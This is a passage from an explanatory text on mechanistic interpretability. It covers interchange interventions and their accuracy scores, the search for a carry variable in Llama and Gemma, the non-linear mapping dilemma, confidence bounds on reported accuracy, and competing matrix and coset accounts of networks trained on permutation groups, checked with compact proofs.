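A causal model can describe a bag of heuristics as well as a tidy algorithm. For sums below 100, a simple bag could have ten rules for the decade ("in the 40s") and ten for the last digit ("ends in 2"). Each rule is a variable that is either on or off, and the answer is the number that fits the most rules that are on.

If researchers swap all ten last-digit rules at once, using 68 as the source, "ends in 2" turns off, "ends in 8" turns on, and the prediction is 48. The two-variable model, which has only D and U, also predicts 48. But if researchers swap only the "ends in 8" rule, it turns on while "ends in 2" stays on, and 42 and 48 tie. The two-variable model cannot describe this state, because U cannot be 2 and 8 at once.

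The two-variable model is therefore a coarser description of the same mechanism. A high IIA for D and U would not be evidence against a bag of heuristics, because each variable could stand for a group of rules.

This test is harder to run on the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. The strict version of the theory requires a separate set of network parts for each variable, but many of the neurons involved have several labels, so swapping one group would also change parts of others. Researchers could merge overlapping labels into one variable or look for a separate direction for each label.

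Redundancy can also make a swap uninformative. In the earlier voting example with four rules, 42 still leads when "even" is turned off. The causal model therefore predicts that swapping in the value from an odd sum won't change the answer. The answer also wouldn't change in a network whose "even" neurons did nothing.

Researchers can avoid this by swapping several overlapping rules together, or by comparing logits as well as answers. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compare logits for a task in which GPT-2 chooses between two names. Their causal model predicts the difference between the names' logits, and after each swap they measure how far the network's actual difference is from the prediction.

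### Hypotheses that hold for only some inputs

A hypothesis can be right for most inputs and still score poorly. Suppose the decade-and-digit model describes what a network does on 70% of sums, and the network does something else on the rest. A swap reliably gives the predicted answer only if both the base and the source are among the 70%. About 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) meet this condition, so the IIA would be about 49% plus any matches by chance.

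The score also does not show which inputs a hypothesis fails on. An IIA of 70% could mean that the hypothesis is perfect for 84% of inputs (each swap uses two inputs, and 0.84² is about 0.7) or that it is unreliable for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore tried assigning different hypotheses to different inputs.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, written as X + Y + Z. It learned to solve all 1,000 problems. They then tested whether each layer represents one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. For example, if the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 5 + 6 + 1, replacing the base's value of X + Y with the source's should give 11 + 8 = 19.

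Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately, but at layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, it never found the partial sums with full accuracy, though it found X + Y more accurately than X + Z or Y + Z. The team thinks this is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

The hypothesis that the layer represents the total was perfect in every layer. It is also uninformative, because swapping the total should simply give the source's answer, however the network calculated it. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model and use it only for inputs that no other hypothesis explains. To divide up the inputs, they took these steps:

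1. For each hypothesis, test every pair of inputs in both directions. Give the pair 1 if both swaps produce the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they did with the others.
3. Add inputs to a set in that order for as long as the average score of the pairs in it stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Assign the largest set to its hypothesis, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
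5. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to a hypothesis other than the trivial one. For addition in layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, the difference disappeared.

The figures are more exact for a logic task in which GPT-2 had to evaluate 64 expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The model could work from the inside out, or first apply the outer "not" to each part, which turns the expression into "X or not Y". In layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the expressions with perfect accuracy, but one combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another 88%. Under the 88% combination, the layer represents whether there is a "not" before X for some expressions, and the value of X after both the inner and outer operations for others.

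At a threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all 64 expressions. So the same hypothesis can cover half of the inputs or all of them, depending on how many failed swaps researchers accept. A threshold of 0.8 is also easier to meet in this task than in addition, because with only two possible answers, many swaps will match the prediction by chance.

The increase from about 50% to 88% probably overstates how much better the combinations are. The algorithm starts with the largest set of inputs that any single hypothesis can explain, so adding hypotheses cannot reduce coverage. It also chooses the inputs using the same swaps that determine the score. For the logic task, the team fitted DAS on 4,096 pairs, exactly the number of possible pairs, so many of the scored pairs had probably appeared in training. Repeating the procedure with arbitrary hypotheses would help show how much coverage comes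 just from being free to add hypotheses and choose inputs.

The procedure also produces lists of inputs, not a rule for when the network uses each method. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of an imagined network that starts with X + Y if X is at most 3 and with Y + Z if X is from 4 to 6. A rule like this would predict what the network does with a new input, but the procedure does not look for one, so researchers would have to find it by examining the lists.

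### Looking for a carried 1

People who add on paper carry a 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models have a variable for the carry. In their causal model, the tens digits and the carry determine the beginning of the answer, and the ones digits determine its end. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping in the source's carry changes the base's carry from 1 to 0, so the predicted answer changes from 42 to 32.

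The team chose half of the sources at random and the other half to change the answer, such as 11 + 71 for the base 17 + 75. About half of the random sources should leave the carry unchanged, so a swap with no effect would match the prediction about 25% of the time. The team searched every layer at the end of the second operand and at the end of the prompt, and used only problems that the models could solve.

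The table shows the IIA for the carry, in percent. Besides DAS, the team tried three ways of selecting parts of the residual stream and also tried swapping the whole vector.

| What they swapped | Llama-3.1 8B, average layer | Llama-3.1 8B, best layer | Gemma-2 2B, average layer | Gemma-2 2B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 54 | 65 | 31 | 35 |
| Selected coordinates | 47 | 58 | 33 | 43 |
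| Selected principal components | 37 | 56 | 32 | 44 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38 | 55 | 32 | 44 |
| Whole vector | 35 | 45 | 29 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues consider the results for Gemma no better than chance and see only "faint signs of success" in Llama. They suspect the results differ because Llama represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses a token for each digit.

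DAS worked much better for some other variables in the same models. On school science questions with four options, its best-layer score for a variable representing the position of the correct option was 84% for Llama and 88% for Gemma. A general failure of the method is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results for the carry.

Sparse autoencoder features were usually no better than the plain coordinates of the residual stream, both for the carry and in most of the benchmark's other tasks. This is a reason for caution about summaries that start from such features, since a clearly labeled feature can still be a poor unit for changing a variable in a causal model.

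The scores may be low because these models have no carry variable. This would fit both the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the helix account, since neither includes a separate carrying step. The search therefore gives no reason to prefer rules over rotation. It is only weak evidence against the idea that Llama adds the way people do on paper, because the carry could be at a position the team did not test.

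Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the models may represent the carry in a way that no fixed set of directions can capture. Finding it would then require a more flexible mapping between the network and the causal model.

### Why flexible mappings can match almost anything

Too much flexibility can make the test meaningless, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS can only rotate the activations before swapping part of them. The definition of causal abstraction would also allow complicated non-linear mappings, as long as they are reversible. The team proved that with such mappings, any algorithm for a task can match any network under five assumptions:

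- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, there is at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Together, the assumptions make it possible to identify an input from the state it produced. A complicated enough mapping can then assign any property of that input to a set of coordinates. After researchers swap those coordinates, the mapping can turn the result into a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

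For example, a strange algorithm for addition could calculate a + 2b and then subtract b. For 18 + 24, the intermediate value is 66, and 66 − 24 = 42. For 33 + 35, the intermediate value is 103. Swapping 103 into the first problem should give 103 − 24 = 79. If the assumptions hold, there is a mapping that makes the network answer 79, even if the network never calculates a + 2b.

The team tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the mappings. They first analyzed a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. It received four short vectors and had to determine whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these two answers agreed.

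With non-linear mappings, the IIA for the variables representing the two equalities was almost perfect in all three layers. With linear mappings, it fell sharply in the third layer, so researchers who used only linear mappings might conclude that the network represents the equalities mainly in earlier layers. The most complicated mappings also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

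The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear mappings reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size.

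This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. A network with random weights has no learned method for choosing the name, so the mapping must have supplied much of the computation. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear mapping scored nearly perfectly from the start of training. The score with a linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

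Sutter and colleagues think it is reasonable to allow only linear mappings, as DAS does, if there is independent evidence that the network represents the variable linearly. But they know of no principled reason to assume linearity in general, and they cite evidence that some networks represent concepts non-linearly. Even linear mappings sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so these mappings may also have learned part of the task.

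Testing the mapping on new examples is a more promising reply. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested non-linear mappings on names that weren't used in training, the mappings did poorly, apparently because they had memorized the training names instead of finding a general variable for order. MIB's private test set for a similar task also uses new names, which makes memorizing names less useful.

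The assumptions may also fail in some networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that different inputs almost certainly produce different states in a transformer with random weights, but their proof assumes that the network calculates with unlimited precision. Some networks may also be unable to produce every output from every layer. In the experiments, some mappings reached a perfect score, but not for every hypothesis. When the algorithm copied the first of the four vectors, the IIA stayed around 50% with every type of mapping, though the team suspects that a larger mapping would have done better.

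Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, since a complicated enough classifier can learn a concept by itself. The remedies that Sutter and colleagues mention include measuring how well the classifier learns arbitrary labels. To apply the same approach to a search for a non-linear carry in Llama, researchers could also search for a meaningless variable such as a + 2b, and for a carry in a copy of Llama with random weights. They could also leave certain operands out of the training pairs. Finding the carry would be good evidence only if the mapping worked on the omitted operands and did much worse in both controls.

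### What a reported accuracy refers to

Even with linear mappings, the same summary can get very different scores depending on how much of the network researchers swap. Asiaee (2026) demonstrates this in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer has 512 neurons, and Asiaee built simpler versions that kept 256 units. In each test, every unit had a fixed chance of receiving its value from another image, in both the simple version and the original. The table shows how often the two networks then gave the same answer.

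| How the simple version was made | 10% chance of a swap | 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons whose activity varies most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge neurons using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random neurons | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The two columns measure accuracy under different tests, so neither is the "true" accuracy. The simpler networks substitute well for the original when a few values change, but poorly when half of them do. If researchers report only an IIA of 99%, readers cannot know how severe the test was.

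The number of swaps also matters. If researchers test n randomly chosen swaps, the measured accuracy is, with a confidence of 1 − δ, within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the accuracy they would get by testing all of them. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

The formula assumes that researchers choose n in advance. If they instead keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, they will tend to overstate the accuracy. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest kind is wide, but a version that accounts for the variation in the results needs far fewer tests. For the network with merged neurons and a 10% chance of a swap, this version needed 342 tests instead of 9,849 to establish an accuracy of at least 95%.

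Researchers who try many layers and report the best one also need wider intervals, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For a search over 64 combinations of layer and position, this raises the margin for 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 6.3 points. Figures reported for the best layer, such as the 65% for the carry in Llama, need this correction unless researchers choose the layer using separate data.

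*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does keep these steps separate. Its method looks for the parts of a network that correspond to a variable without running DAS on every possible location. On one set of pairs, it measures how swapping each variable changes the causal model's output and how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output. It then matches variables to parts with similar effects. It uses a second set of pairs to choose the number of parts and the strength of the change, and a third to measure the IIA.

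This method accurately located the carries in a small recurrent network trained to add four-bit binary numbers, so swapping can find a carry in a network that has one. The same search might not work in Llama, which is much larger. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, using the method to choose where to run DAS made the search about 20 times faster with similar accuracy.

The adjustable strength changes what a high score means. If an activation is 2 on the base and 5 on the source, an ordinary swap sets it to 5. Doubling the strength doubles the change, which sets it to 8, a value the network may never produce by itself. The answer may still match the prediction, but this shows only that researchers can control the output from that location, not that the network stores the variable there in a form they can read. Chang and colleagues make a similar distinction and caution that even a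 high IIA supports a match only for the pairs tested. A guarantee for every input would require an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof.

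## Two rival accounts of the same small network

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when it is small enough that they can check its behavior on every input and prove theorems about it. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine permutations (rearrangements of a fixed number of objects) and described different mechanisms.

### Permutations of three objects

There are six ways to rearrange three objects, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as one of the six, and every rearrangement has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, but with rearrangements the order matters. Below, ab means doing b first and then a.

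The six permutations form three pairs according to where they move the object in position 3. Two leave it there, two move it to position 1, and two move it to position 2. The pair that leaves it there is a subgroup, because combining its members never produces any of the other four permutations. The three pairs are cosets of this subgroup. Larger groups have many more subgroups, each with its own cosets.

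A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For example, each permutation of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with corners labeled 1, 2 and 3, which a 2 × 2 matrix ρ can describe. The trace of ρ, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for a swap of two objects and −1 for a permutation that moves all three.

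We can use this to find ab by multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b), then multiplying the result by the inverse of ρ(c) for each candidate answer c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, and its trace reaches the maximum of 2.

### Neurons that multiply matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks use this method. Their main network combined permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and gave each candidate answer c the logit

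bias(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · max(0, lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

Each neuron i adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b, and replaces a negative sum with 0 (ReLU). The number uᵢ(c) determines how the neuron affects the answer c. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the traces are the same cosines that Nanda and colleagues found earlier.

As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices and is the five-object counterpart of the triangle. They also found that the lookup numbers for a and b varied in only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one number for even or odd.

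They also looked for the product ρ(ab) in the neurons. In the 119 neurons that handled the 4 × 4 representation, it explained only 11.3% of the variance in activity, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 39.6% and 37.1%. But removing the small ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the rest made no difference.

This shows that the network depends on information about the product, but not how its neurons obtain that information. Each neuron can only add two numbers and cut off negative sums, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how neurons that do this can multiply two matrices.

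### Neurons that mark cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that the neurons check which cosets the answer belongs to. For example, a made-up neuron for three objects could check whether the object in position 3 ends up in position 1. Permutation b moves this object to some position p, and permutation a then moves whatever is in position q to position 1, so the object ends up in position 1 exactly when p = q.

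The neuron can assign the numbers 2, 0 and −2 to the three positions and subtract the number for p from the number for q.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| q = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| q = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The result is 0 only if the object ends up in position 1. ReLU also turns negative results into 0, so an active neuron shows that the object ends up elsewhere, but an inactive neuron doesn't show that it ends up in position 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the result is negative. Both neurons raise the logits of answers that move the object to a position other than 1. Nine such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any permutation of three objects, while five objects need 25 checks.

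If this is right, a neuron's lookup number should be the same for all permutations in a coset. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all subgroups for the one that minimized

(sum of the variances within each coset) / (variance over all permutations)

They trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six. The ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons and below one millionth for most. Removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

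We have no reason to expect this pattern from a network that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues also found that neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that fitted different but closely related subgroups, even though such neurons often shared a representation. Apart from the even-or-odd case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices.

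Much of the earlier evidence is compatible with both accounts. In the triangle representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that stay in place. The trace for a candidate c is therefore one less than the number of objects that c and ab move to the same position. Counting those objects is equivalent to counting the cosets that c and ab share, so a network that counts shared cosets would have logits that follow the traces, even without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

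The coset account has a gap too, because cosets alone do not explain why each trained neuron uses a single representation. In this example, using a single representation requires the three numbers to add up to 0. But the made-up neuron would also work with 7, 6 and 1, since the difference would still be 0 only when p and q are equal.

### An account that includes both

The triangle shows where such numbers come from. If it stands on a base 4 units wide, centered at 0, its corners have horizontal positions of −2, 0 and 2. Every permutation puts each corner at one of these three positions. A neuron that uses one corner's final position has the same lookup number for every permutation in a coset, and that number is also a combination of entries from a single representation's matrices.

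Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found this structure in trained networks. For five objects, the triangle's corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. There is at least one neuron for each pair of points v and w, and together they give answer c the logit

−Σ (vᵀρ(c)w) · max(0, vᵀρ(a)d − dᵀρ(b)w)

where d is the direction in which positions are measured, horizontal in the triangle example. Because all the neurons share the same d, the correct answer wins by the same margin on every pair of inputs.

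This also explained a puzzling result from the first study. Permutations of five objects have a second representation with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned it less often. Its smallest set of points has 10 members instead of five, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Judging the accounts by proof

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by turning them into proofs of a network's accuracy. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation, such as a list of the points each neuron uses, and takes these steps:

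1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead of every other answer in the idealized network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can change this lead.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the lead is 5 and the real logits can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because step 3 compares the idealized network with the real weights. A bad explanation gives a low guaranteed accuracy.

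Checking all 14,400 pairs directly takes time proportional to m·n³, where m is the number of neurons and n is the number of permutations. With the point-based explanation, one pair is enough for step 2 because the lead is always the same. The whole proof then takes time proportional to m·n². The table shows the averages for 100 networks.

| Method | Time | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
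| Proof from the point-based account | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |
| Proof from the coset account | – | 0% |

The 50.4% average combines two very different groups. About half the networks had a guarantee near 100%, and most of the others had a guarantee of 0%. The team found that 45 networks deviated from the explanation, for example because their neurons did not share one direction d. The other 55 averaged 91.7%. The failures were useful because they showed which networks the team did not yet understand.

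The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may be stronger than necessary, so a supporter of the coset account might find a better proof. The comparison also includes no separate proof based on matrix multiplication, although they report that they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

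Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and the results matched their expectations. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups that could produce useful cosets, so the coset account cannot apply. The table compares accuracy after each intervention.

| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
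|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lookup tables for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs in one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs in both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss for addition, as it had in the network Stander and colleagues studied. They had considered that reduction especially hard for the matrix account to explain. ReLU turns x into (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so using |x| instead roughly doubles the remaining signal, with or without cosets.

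### Why a better explanation gives a better proof

The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy whatever they attend to.

The table shows what different proofs achieved on average.

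| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last proof is short because it uses the explanation. If the network barely attends to numbers far below the largest one, the proof can assume their worst possible effect instead of checking each of them. But the network does attend to them a little, so this assumption lowers the guarantee.

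A proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values instead of their averages. A more complete explanation shortens the proof because one argument covers many inputs, while a more accurate one tightens the guarantee because it leaves less to assume the worst about. For instance, the 70.2% proof separates the average effect of certain components from their small variations. Without this separation, a proof with about the same number of operations guarantees only 34.9%.

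*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. A faithfulness score measures only accuracy, so a list of every neuron in the network would score perfectly.

### A sum over neurons as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a very short description of what hundreds of neurons do together. They studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. As in the network of Nanda and colleagues, each neuron mostly uses one frequency. It also has its own angle φ. If x is the angle of a + b on the circle for that frequency and y is the angle of candidate c, the neuron contributes an amount proportional to

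max(0, cos(x/2 + φ)) · cos(y + 2φ)

Imagine this value as the height of a rectangle whose width comes from the neuron's weights. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve:

∫ max(0, cos(x/2 + φ)) · cos(y + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(x − y)

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when y equals x, which is the correct answer. The network also multiplies it by a factor that is the same for all neurons with that frequency. This factor is close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, and the network compensates with a second frequency twice as high.

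The error of this summary is the difference between the rectangles and the true area, divided by the average size of the area. To bound this error without trying every input, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, as above. The x/2 part has no net area. For the |x|/2 part, the slope of |cos(x/2 + φ)| · cos(y + 2φ) is never more than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle.

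In Yip and colleagues' main network, the angles for one frequency are an average of 0.054 radians apart. If they were evenly spaced, with each neuron in the middle of its rectangle, this argument would give an upper bound of about 20% on the error. The real angles are less evenly spaced, so the bound is looser. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as informative, and they obtained one in time proportional to the number of parameters in the MLP layer.

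### When two explanations really conflict

Even a network with six hidden neurons can have several explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

Many different parts of the network computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and a single part could have several consistent sets of labels. The team also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, and each reached 100% accuracy at several locations in the network.

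Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locations. This definition is broad enough to include explanations that could both be true. A network may carry several copies of the same information, as with color and motion in the prefrontal cortex, and two explanations may describe different copies.

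A stricter criterion is that two accounts conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention. For example, a neuron in a network that computes XOR might represent "A or B" in one account and "A but not B" in another. Both accounts describe algorithms that give the right answer on all four inputs. But if we run the network with both inputs at 0 and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a run with A = 0 and B = 1, the first account predicts that the neuron and the answer both change from 0 to 1. The second predicts that neither changes, so at most one of the predictions can be right.

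If the accounts instead concern different neurons, they may agree on the result of every intervention. They conflict only if they also make claims about each other's neurons, for example that no other part of the network affects the answer. The criterion also requires researchers to specify in advance how each account maps onto the network, because a flexible enough non-linear mapping can make almost any prediction come true.

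By this standard, the two accounts of permutation networks conflict less than their authors suggested. Removing the information about ρ(ab) should ruin the network under either account, because coset membership can be calculated from the entries of ρ(ab). A better test would replace a neuron's lookup number for a with its number for another permutation in the same coset. The coset account predicts no change, while the matrix account makes no prediction because it does not specify which matrix entries each neuron combines. The point-based account supplies that detail.

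### Obstacles in larger models

All these proofs concern networks with one layer. The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identified in 2024 is that small errors add up. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each deviate from an explanation by 0.1, in random directions. The deviations mostly cancel, so the total is typically around 1. But a proof that doesn't account for the directions must allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee that it is.

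Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in their small transformers. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. Simplifying the product as a whole caused only a small error. When they simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest arguments about typical errors as an alternative to strict proofs.

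This is harder for deeper networks because, as Yip and colleagues point out, each layer needs its own explanation. Without ReLU or a similar operation between them, the layers would reduce to a single matrix. A proof also needs a precise claim about a defined set of inputs, which is possible for two-digit addition but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Even for addition, a proof based on the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to assume the worst-case reconstruction error from the transcoder at every layer.
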